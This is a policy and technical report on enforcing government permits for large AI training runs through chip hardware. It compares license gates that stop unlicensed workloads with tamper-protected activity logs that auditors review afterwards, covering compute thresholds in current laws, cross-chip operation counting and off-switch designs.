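# License gates and activity logs on AI chips as ways to enforce training permits

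## Training permits, compute thresholds and the two chip designs

A training permit is a government's permission to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. No large-scale permit system appears to exist, though legislators and researchers have proposed several. All of them would be hard to enforce because training takes place inside private data centers, where officials cannot easily tell how large a run is or whether it has a permit. One way to enforce permits is through the chips that do the computing. With a license gate, chips stop or slow down when a large workload lacks a valid signed permission. An activity log instead lets every workload run and keeps a protected record of it, which an auditor later compares with the permit.

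### Counting the compute of a training run

Training begins with a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that such a network has no intelligent capabilities. Chips then pass batch after batch of data through the network, each time measuring the error in its output and shifting each parameter slightly to reduce it. For a language model the data are tokens, or fragments of words, and a large training run covers trillions of them. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange results as they go.

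Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, so its size fits in one number: the total of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, a common rule of thumb is

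C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each training token, a parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the network processes the token, and roughly four more when the chips calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^26 operations. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) quotes the European Commission's guidelines, which also treat compute as proportional to parameters times training examples.

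The other estimate, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the average number of operations each chip completes per second. A worked example in PPC Land's trade-press report *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* equates 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip with 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 4.9 × 10^14 per second. At a rounded 5 × 10^14 per second, a developer with 50,000 such chips would need 93 days for the run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The choice of method matters for enforcement because the model-based figure depends on what the developer discloses about its model, while data-center operators already record chip-hours for billing, and a chip can in principle count its own operations.

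*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed hardware mechanisms, identifies three properties that distinguish compute from data and algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical facilities and a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for capability. A developer can also calculate this number before training starts, as a permit rule requires, whereas tests of the finished model come too late.

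Compute is still only a proxy, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Ansari reports that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold tenfold and reviewing it periodically. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing European threshold within months and found no commitment from the Commission to change it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). A permit rule with a fixed threshold would cover more developers every year. If engineers built that threshold into chips, they would also need a safe way to change it later.

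### What the law requires in December 2026

Four laws impose duties based on a training-compute threshold. In the EU AI Act, *Article 51* sets the threshold and *Article 52* sets out the procedure (European Commission text). The other three are US state laws: *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

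| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Official approval before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish and report; file a disclosure statement before developing | None: filing and payment suffice |
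| Illinois Act | 10^26 | Publish and report; file a disclosure statement; undergo a yearly independent audit | None: filing and payment suffice |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". (The European Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.) The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition or of learning that it will. PPC Land reports from the Commission's guidelines that companies allocate compute for large runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the associated duties. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for consent before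 training.

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original run and any later fine-tuning by the developer, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. This complicates any chip mechanism, because a short run on a few chips can push a model over the threshold if the earlier training came close. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, by the time they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These duties all concern documents, and developers don't need permission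 to train a model.

New York comes closest to a permit, though its requirement amounts to a registration. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. After that, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. This is a legal condition on training, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. But the statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact persons. It doesn't describe individual training runs, and the act doesn't provide for reviewing them. The developer renews the statement every two years, however many models it trains in between.

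Illinois has the same filing rule from the same day, with yearly renewal. Unlike California and New York, it also requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor in whom it has no financial interest and give that auditor the unredacted material. The auditor reports on the quality of the company's internal controls and on whether the company followed the act's rules on its safety framework. The act does not require the report to measure how much computing the company's chips did. It therefore provides part of what an activity log would need, an outside examiner with a right of access, but no technical record for that examiner to check.

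Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training above a compute threshold and very large computing clusters to the US federal government, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. The bills now before Congress do not obviously lead towards training permits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models. It also lists the Chip Security Act, a bill on chip exports, among the candidates for inclusion in the annual defense bill.

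Ansari finds that the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None includes an independent technical check that the figures are accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. A permit rule would have the same weakness, with higher stakes, because a false figure would let a developer avoid asking for permission.

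### Permit proposals, and the difference between a permit and a license

The best-known American proposal, a 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, called for licensing advanced AI models. Smith, a policy analyst at the research institute RAND, outlined how such a regime could work. A government could require permission at three points: when a company assembles a large computing cluster, when a developer trains a model on it, and when the developer releases the model. In his example, Microsoft would hold an approval for its data centers, and OpenAI would apply once to train a model in one of them and again before offering the model to customers.

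Smith argues for acting before release because some harm can occur during training. For example, a rival state could steal a powerful model from a poorly secured cluster before any rule about deployment applied. He acknowledges that overbroad rules could entrench a handful of large companies or halt progress unnecessarily, and that the federal government lacks the expertise to judge applications. He recommends a well-funded regulator that can move quickly, but building one would be difficult.

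Other proposals would work internationally or require less than a permit. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" from Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine caps on operations, licenses delivered to chips offline and chip registries. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests preregistration, in which anyone with many chips would declare in advance what they would train and what safety measures and tests they would use. A regulator could turn that declaration into a permit application by reserving the right to refuse it.

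In this report, "permit" means the regulator's legal decision, and "license" means the signed digital message that implements it on a chip. Smith uses "license" for the legal permission, as most lawyers would, while engineers use it for data that a chip checks.

A company may hold a valid permit while its chips stand idle because the server that issues licenses has failed. A thief with the regulator's signing key could produce licenses that chips accept for a run that nobody approved. A permit can also contain conditions that no chip can check. Smith, for example, would require dangerous-capability tests at intervals during training and secure handling of the weights. A chip that counts operations cannot detect whether a test was honest. To enforce such a condition through the hardware, an official must decide that the company has breached it and then withhold the next license.

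### Four terms from computer security

Firmware is the software stored on a device to start it and control its hardware. It runs below the operating system and the user's programs. Both chip designs depend on firmware, since anyone who can replace it can probably remove the check or falsify the record.

A digital signature is a short piece of data computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but cannot use the public key to sign anything. The regulator or its agent would sign licenses with a secret key. Each chip would contain its own secret key, called the device key, to sign its statements and records.

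A nonce is a number used only once. The chip puts a new nonce in each license request, and the license must contain the same number, so a license copied from earlier traffic will not work.

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, firmware or activity. An outsider can use the chip's public key to check that the chip's private key signed the statement, but the content is only as reliable as the chip's hardware and firmware.

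### One run under a gate and under a log

Suppose a law requires a permit for training runs above 10^26 operations. The developer from the earlier example, which has 50,000 chips and plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, describes the run in its application and receives a permit.

With license gates, the developer's chips need licenses before it can begin training at full scale. Each license must have a valid signature, the right nonce and an allowance, meaning an amount of computation or time. The chips verify the licenses and start work, and the developer obtains new ones as the allowances run out. A developer without a permit would get no licenses. If everything works, its chips would stop or slow down once the gate detected a large workload, which would prevent it from training the unlawful model.

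With activity logs, the developer can start training at any time. During the run, each chip or the equipment beside it records evidence, such as counts of operations or snapshots of the weights, and protects the record with a device key. An auditor later compares records from a sample of the chips with the permit. A developer without a permit could train for the full 93 days and finish with a working model. The regulator would then have evidence for a fine or a prosecution if the auditor had found the right chips and the records were intact. An audit during the run could catch the developer sooner, but an official would still have to order the developer to stop.

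Yonadav Shavit proposed this form of log in 2023, when he was a doctoral researcher at Harvard. As an essay in Asterisk describes it, chips would occasionally store snapshots of their computations, and a regulator would check them against the training run that the developer preregistered. An algorithm would first process the snapshots to hide the most sensitive details of the model. According to the essay, the scheme still faces open research problems, could leak trade secrets and might prove unwieldy because of its costs.

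The licensing idea developed in 2024 through work by RAND, the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and the researcher James Petrie. These proposals grew largely out of export control, which aims to keep chips from the wrong users abroad, whereas a domestic permit rule deals with rather different people. According to Ansari, the RAND proposal would use the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100 and add logic to enforce a maximum set by a license. Petrie has described small security blocks spread across the chip that track an allowance, which shrinks with each authorized computation.

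The H100 already has counters, but its makers meant them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they are weak evidence against a determined cheat. Ansari considers tamper-resistant metering on the chip technically plausible but says it still needs research and development, and cites Barnett and colleagues on the lack of working prototypes. Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the CNAS report, estimated that development would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

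In the example, each of the 50,000 chips performs only 4 × 10^21 operations during the whole run, so a counter on one chip never comes near the legal threshold of 10^26. A single chip working alone at that speed would need more than 6,000 years to reach it. A gate can stop the right workload, and a log can provide evidence against the right developer, only if there is some way to link one chip's work to the work of thousands of others.

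## How a chip can tell that it is part of a large training run

To enforce the threshold in hardware, engineers have to turn a figure for the whole run into something that a chip or group of chips can measure.

Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. During training it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so assume that it reaches 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Then

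10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer can spread those chip-days over a few chips for years or over many chips for days.

| Chips in the run | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Operations per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10^22 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10^21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 10^20 |

All four rows describe a run that just reaches the legal threshold, yet the work per chip differs by a factor of a thousand.

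### A fixed budget for each chip

The simplest hardware rule gives each chip a fixed budget of operations and stops the chip when the budget runs out. Suppose a regulator has million-chip clusters in mind and sets the budget at 10^20 operations, which a chip would use up in about 2.9 days at the speed above. A company that runs 1,000 chips to answer users' questions would lose its service within three days. Its chips would have done a total of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold, and none of them for training. But a developer with a million chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations without any chip exceeding its budget.

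Changing the budget doesn't help much. With a budget of 10^21 per chip, the small company could work for a month before its chips stopped, but the million chips could together reach 10^27. A monthly quota of 10^20 per chip would let the small company continue indefinitely, but its chips would be idle nine days out of ten.

Petrie designed his allowances for export control, where per-chip budgets make more sense. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), he aimed only to enable or disable chips, without fine-grained control over their use. Under a domestic permit rule, the owner is usually entitled to the chip and needs permission for only one kind of use. A regulator could keep renewing lawful users' allowances, but deciding which renewals to refuse would require information that no single chip has.

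### Adding up the work of linked chips

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, outline a way to count operations across chips. A security component, which they call an interlock, would sit between each chip and the network, so that all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through it. The interlock would keep a list of every source whose work could have influenced the data on its chip, with an operation count for each source. The procedure has four steps:

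1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock creates a new session number for the chip and sets its count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the interlock updates the count. It could read the chip's performance counters, scan the code that the chip executes, or estimate the figure from power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its interlock places the whole list in front of the data.
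4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own list. For a source already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The list has to keep the sources separate because data often travels back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A counts its own 2,000 only once and gets the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that training chips exchange.

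A license gate could compare the total number of operations in a training run with the legal threshold and require a license only above it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists such a rule as a possible use of the hardware. An activity log could store the same total for an auditor. It could also support a signed claim that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure.

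Training needs a great deal of data from outside the cluster, and a developer could bring in the half-finished weights of an earlier run as if they were ordinary data, so that the operation count restarted from zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the incoming data and vouch for its origin, or that the interlock could refuse data until a set time after someone first registered it. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hamper two clusters secretly working in parallel.

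The method measures influence, which is broader than training. A chip that loads a model's weights would also inherit the operation count attached to them, so under a strict reading, a chip that only answered questions with a model whose count was 2 × 10^26 would be over the threshold from its first answer. The gate would therefore need a second test to distinguish using a model from training one. The hardware is also still a proposal, and Petrie and Aarne's 2025 plan treats the secure enclosure and the processor that does the counting as separate development projects.

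### Limits on the size of a linked cluster

A regulator could limit how many chips work together instead of counting operations. As the table shows, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so a developer confined to clusters of that size could hardly train such a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this limit. In one, the manufacturer assembles a fixed pod whose chips have fast links to each other and only slow links to anything outside. In the other, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of the chips it exchanges data with, up to a maximum number of chips. The second version fits a permit rule better because the regulator could raise the maximum for a developer with a permit.

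Related thresholds already measure a cluster's speed instead of the size of a run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the "Pause Button" proposal, mentions 10^20 operations per second as a typical figure for cluster capacity. That equals 100,000 of the example chips at full speed. According to Ansari, the revoked American executive order applied the same figure to clusters with network links above 100 gigabits per second.

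Finding out where a cluster ends is the hard part. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management software covers more of the network, but the operator controls it. Data centers also differ in their network layouts and suppliers. Encrypting all traffic between chips could solve the problem, because whoever issued the decryption keys would decide which chips could join the cluster. Any such scheme must let operators replace failed chips, which happens regularly in a large cluster and is especially awkward in a fixed pod.

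Cluster limits also depend on large runs needing fast connections among all their chips, which is becoming less true. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 each used several data centers. In data-parallel training, several copies of a model learn from different data and periodically combine their changes. Newer algorithms reduce this exchange, often by a factor of up to 500. INTELLECT-1 was trained over the ordinary internet, and its sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way had about 10 billion parameters and did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, so in 2025 the method was well short of the frontier.

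Low-communication training does not reduce the number of operations, as Kryś and colleagues stress. A developer still needs 2.9 million chip-days, spread across more sites. The count that travels with the data should therefore work better against this kind of training than a limit on fast links, because even one exchange every 38 minutes would carry the lists from site to site. The count would work only if the chips at every site had the counting hardware.

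### A declaration that someone checks later

Under the third option, the developer declares which chips will work on which run, when, and for what purpose. This requires no new counting hardware, but someone has to check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne note that a developer with its own data center could claim that 80% of its computing served users when all of it went into one training run. It could also present successive parts of one large run as unrelated runs.

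Counting chip-hours is the easiest check. The threshold corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours on the example chip. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without needing to look at the customer's code or data. Linking chips through the customer's account is simple, but the total omits work at other cloud companies and in the developer's own buildings, and it includes every hour spent on something other than training.

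To remove those other hours, an examiner has to tell training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Physical measurements can help because about two-thirds of the operations in training go to adjusting the model's parameters, which inference doesn't do. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. They measured power, temperature, memory use and other quantities once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mislabeled 3.06% of the non-training samples as training.

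An examiner can also take measurements from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of undisguised work. From these they separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the parameters.

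These are good results for cooperative users, but they come from small installations. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight. Detection rates also fell for some forms of disguised training. More importantly for a permit rule, both classifiers identify training of any size, including a student's small experiment that needs no permit. A classifier can remove inference from a total, but the total still has to come from linked counts, accounts or declarations.

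### Work that blurs the count

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Chips that write the answers do the same kind of calculation as chips serving customers, so a power reading could easily place them under inference. Counting by data flow would include their work once the answers reached the chips that update the model. But Petrie and Aarne concede that this method may miss operations spent on failed attempts that a chip never passes on. A regulator would have to decide whether abandoned answers count, because engineers cannot determine that from the hardware.

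Fine-tuning adds to the operation count from a model's original training. If the original training took 9.9 × 10^25 operations, another 2 × 10^24 would take the model over the threshold, and 10,000 chips could perform them in less than six days. Neither the size of the cluster nor the length of the job would attract attention. To detect this, the chips need the earlier count, which in Petrie and Aarne's design could accompany the weights as a signed certificate. If the original training took place on older chips without counters, the count has to come from the developer's documents.

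Detecting a run that is split over time also depends on knowing its history. When a run is split across sites, it can also be unclear who is responsible for detecting it, because each cloud company may have only part of the evidence. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a split will be difficult to detect unless the companies share information, and that the later stages of training are particularly well suited to distributed hardware. Developers can split or interrupt a run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity at one site, so doing either is not in itself a sign of evasion.

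### What an error does in a gate and in a log

Some errors matter less when the system adds them up before acting. Suppose a company serves users with 50,000 chips, and a classifier mistakes a random 3.06% of this work for training. These errors would add up to about 1,530 chip-days per day and take more than five years to reach 2.9 million chip-days. A gate that reacted to each reading would be interrupting about 1,500 chips at any moment.

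Errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier that misreads one unusual service will probably misread it on every chip, and then 50,000 chips would reach the threshold in 58 days. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found errors of this kind. Kimpson recorded the electric current of one H200 during declared work and tested whether a monitor could detect departures from that work. With complete recordings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When the recordings omitted idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was lawfully idle.

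When a log produces such a false alarm, the company can show the auditor what its chips were doing, and the auditor can correct the total while the service continues. If the company doesn't want to reveal the work, Petrie and Aarne suggest that it reproduce the false alarm with a different lawful workload. With a gate, the same alarm stops the chips, so customers lose their service before the error is corrected, and the resulting losses can be large.

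Training that the monitor misses is also easier to detect later with a log than with a gate. In another of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the alarm level included idle periods, but the recordings of normal work used to train the monitor did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. An auditor who later discovered the mistake could reanalyze the stored measurements, and Petrie and Aarne propose rechecking old records whenever the classifier improves. A gate with the same fault would also have let the training through, and without stored measurements nobody could check it again.

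License gates and activity logs therefore call for different settings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a chip is being used for training, and its user chooses how high that probability must be before the system reacts. They expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting that catches every training run, and a cloud company to prefer one that rarely flags lawful customers. A regulator using logs can choose the sensitive setting if auditors have time to check the extra flags. A gate with that setting would stop more lawful work, while a more lenient one would let more unlicensed runs through.

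## How a license gate works

A license gate lets a chip run only while it holds unused permission. Each permission runs out by itself, so an authority can stop a chip by sending no more. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. If chips instead ran until they received an order to stop, the owner, who controls every cable into the building, could keep them running by blocking the order. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

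### One license cycle

The basic cycle is easiest to follow in the design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It runs as follows:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero, and a circuit on it generates a random nonce.
2. The owner's software collects the nonce and forwards it to the authority that signs licenses.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its secret signing key and sends back the result, which is the license.
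4. The chip uses the authority's public key to check the signature, and checks that the license matches its current nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation that the gate controls reduces the allowance by one.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working until another valid license arrives.

The authority does not need to trust whoever carries these messages, because the signature and the nonce reveal altered or reused licenses. An owner who deletes a license only stops their own chips. Licenses can therefore be delivered by any route, including on a storage device carried into a building with no internet connection. Nvidia already offers something similar for its commercial software. Customers can run a license server inside their own data center, disconnected from Nvidia's licensing portal, and load the licenses by hand.

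The cycle does not specify how the authority decides in step 3. The chip can verify only that the holder of the signing key approved the request.

### A gate in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs no new circuits. A manufacturer could add it to suitable existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the gate would probably be simpler to develop than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of workload.

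This version normally uses numbered licenses instead of nonces. A license is a small signed file that contains the identity of one chip, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second.

At startup the chip verifies its firmware. It then looks in its memory for a license with the chip's identity, a valid signature and a higher number than any license it has used. If it finds one, it records the new number, so that the same license cannot work twice, and begins counting down. If it finds no valid license, it reports an error and does no computation.

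Two security features are essential. The chip must accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer and reject older versions that lack the gate. It also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite, to store the chip's identity and the numbers of used licenses. Petrie rates three further features as moderately important: a way for the chip to prove its firmware version and license use (attestation), several usage meters whose readings the chip can compare, and protection that reveals or resists tampering.

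Nvidia's product description for the H100 mentions signed firmware and protection against reverting to older versions. Petrie infers that the chip must also have some protected memory, but it was unclear how much was free. Such memory often consists of microscopic fuses that can't be restored once blown, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, each license would have to last at least 18 days for 100 spare fuses to cover five years. Without enough memory, the chip could use the nonce cycle instead and request a new license at every startup.

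The design's main weakness is physical attack. The gate depends on the protected memory, the usage meter and the mechanism that stops the chip, and an attacker who can open the equipment may be able to interfere with one of them. Petrie expects this to require expensive tools and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Inspections would also help, since a company that tampered with a large cluster would have to hide the evidence on every chip. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends starting with licenses in firmware, then adding hardware that shows signs of tampering, and later hardware that resists it. Hardware that shows signs of tampering could be enough where inspectors occasionally examine the chips. A domestic regulator could arrange these inspections more easily than an export-control agency could for chips abroad.

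### Thousands of gates on one chip

The 2025 design replaces the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block has its own source of random numbers, signature checker and allowance. It also performs an ordinary function the chip needs, such as directing data left or right according to its address. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing that function, and the chip's calculations go wrong. To use the chip without licenses, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging their ordinary functions.

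Each block is small, since a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Adding them would also take engineering effort, and Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout and that a flaw in them could stop lawful work. Manufacturers cannot add the blocks to chips they have already sold, so the license gate would spread only as owners replaced their hardware.

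Every block on a chip needs its own license, so a large developer would need a very large number of them. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licenses a day. The authority would have to sign a billion licenses a day, or about 11,600 per second. Officials could decide whether the developer may continue, but software would have to sign the licenses.

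Petrie uses a similar calculation to show that nonces will not repeat. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Petrie assumes 36 × 10^12 earlier licenses and puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of them at about 10^-25. The footnote for the license count multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licenses a day and five years, which gives only 3.65 × 10^12. The printed count would require 10,000 blocks per chip. The conclusion still holds, since the smaller number makes a match ten times less likely.

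The number of blocks affects how much data leaves the building. A thousand blocks would produce 16 kilobytes of nonces per chip, and 10,000 would produce 160 kilobytes. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is close to the lower figure. He notes that operators of isolated data centers may worry about any regular outgoing data, because it could conceal something else.

A chip could combine several types of block, so that one mathematical discovery or design error would not defeat all of them. Some blocks could replace the random nonce with a counter made of about 2,000 fuses, enough for daily licenses over five years. Others could avoid cryptography and share a 10,000-bit secret with the authority. Each license would reveal 50 bits that the block chose at random. After 100 licenses, an attacker would have seen at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits. That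 would take roughly 34 million guesses, or about a year if the block allowed one guess per second. Because its supply of secret bits is limited, this type of block suits monthly licenses and chips that rarely restart.

### Classes of attack and their defenses

Petrie's two designs protect against the same broad classes of attack in different ways.

| Class of attack | Defense in the firmware gate | Defense in the security blocks |
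|---|---|---|
| Changing the gate's instructions | Signed firmware and a bar on older versions | The checks are part of the circuits |
| Using a license twice or on several chips | License numbers and fixed chip identities | A separate, fresh nonce for every block |
| Falsifying the usage count | Several meters; a mismatch cancels the remaining allowance | Thousands of separate counts |
| Causing brief faults so that a check fails | Depends on how the manufacturer builds the gate | Fault detectors, varied timing and many independent checks |
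| Altering the hardware | Tamper-evident packaging and inspections | Tiny circuits placed close to essential functions; secure enclosures |
| Adding a hidden flaw during design or manufacture | Independent review and rewards for finding flaws | Audits of the design and examination of sample chips |

None of these defenses helps against a stolen signing key.

The security blocks only have to make it impractical to unlock 10,000 or more chips. This standard is sensible for a training permit because a few unlocked chips could not complete a run above the threshold in any useful time. The evidence that the blocks can meet it is still theoretical. Ansari rates embedded off-switches, like on-chip metering, as still requiring research and development. He also notes that spreading the blocks across the chip leaves them without a single protective boundary, so the design depends on their number.

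### Operating licenses in FlexHEG

A different kind of gate would check the work to determine whether it needs a license. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design by Petrie and colleagues, encloses the AI chip and a second, general-purpose processor in a tamper-proof case. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the chip and everything outside it. One of its tasks would be to keep the running count of operations described in the previous section.

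The guarantee processor can observe the workload, so its rules can require an operating license for only some work. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, for example, only very large training runs would need a license, which the authority could grant after the developer passed an audit. The license could expire after a set time, so the authority could end permission by not renewing it. The same hardware could also require a license for all use, and would then work like Petrie's other gates.

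The enclosure has to withstand governments as well as companies, because FlexHEG's designers want rival states to rely on it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible attempt to evade them would succeed. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari notes that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

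Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every, say, three months and block the chip if none arrived. This would keep the security software current, but it would also act as a second gate on everyone, since even a company that never trains a large model might depend on an authority to keep its chips working.

| | Firmware gate | Security blocks | FlexHEG operating license |
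|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the check | Existing firmware and protected memory | Thousands of circuits across the chip | A processor beside the chip in a sealed case |
| What the license limits | Clock cycles | Operations that each block performs | Time, or whatever the rule specifies |
| Work that needs a license | All work | All work | All work, large runs only, or one particular run |
| Hardware needed | Some existing chips may suffice | A new generation of chips | A secure enclosure and an additional processor |
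| Main difficulty | Physical attack on a few parts | Cannot tell which workload is running | Complex, with a single point of failure |

### How long a license should last

A refusal takes effect only when the chips have used up their existing allowances. The amount of training a developer can still do equals the number of chips times their speed times the time left on the licenses. For the example chip from the previous section, which performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the figures are:

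| Chips | After a one-day license | After a seven-day license |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

A one-week license allows an owner of 50,000 chips to do about an eighth of the computation needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. An owner of a million chips could complete a training run of more than twice the threshold in that week, so refusing to renew the license might come too late to prevent the model. An authority would therefore have to give the largest owners the shortest licenses, although they would also lose the most money from an interruption.

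Petrie's 2025 paper proposes licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. The numbered licenses in the 2024 design protect owners better against interruptions, because the authority can issue several in advance and the chip can move from one to the next without contacting anyone. But an owner could also save these licenses and keep running the chip after the authority had decided to stop issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

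A nonce makes it harder to store licenses, since each license works only for a request the chip has already made. The owner might still request many in a row and build up a large allowance inside the chip. Petrie's rules set no maximum allowance, so either the chip would need a cap or the authority would have to limit how many licenses it signs.

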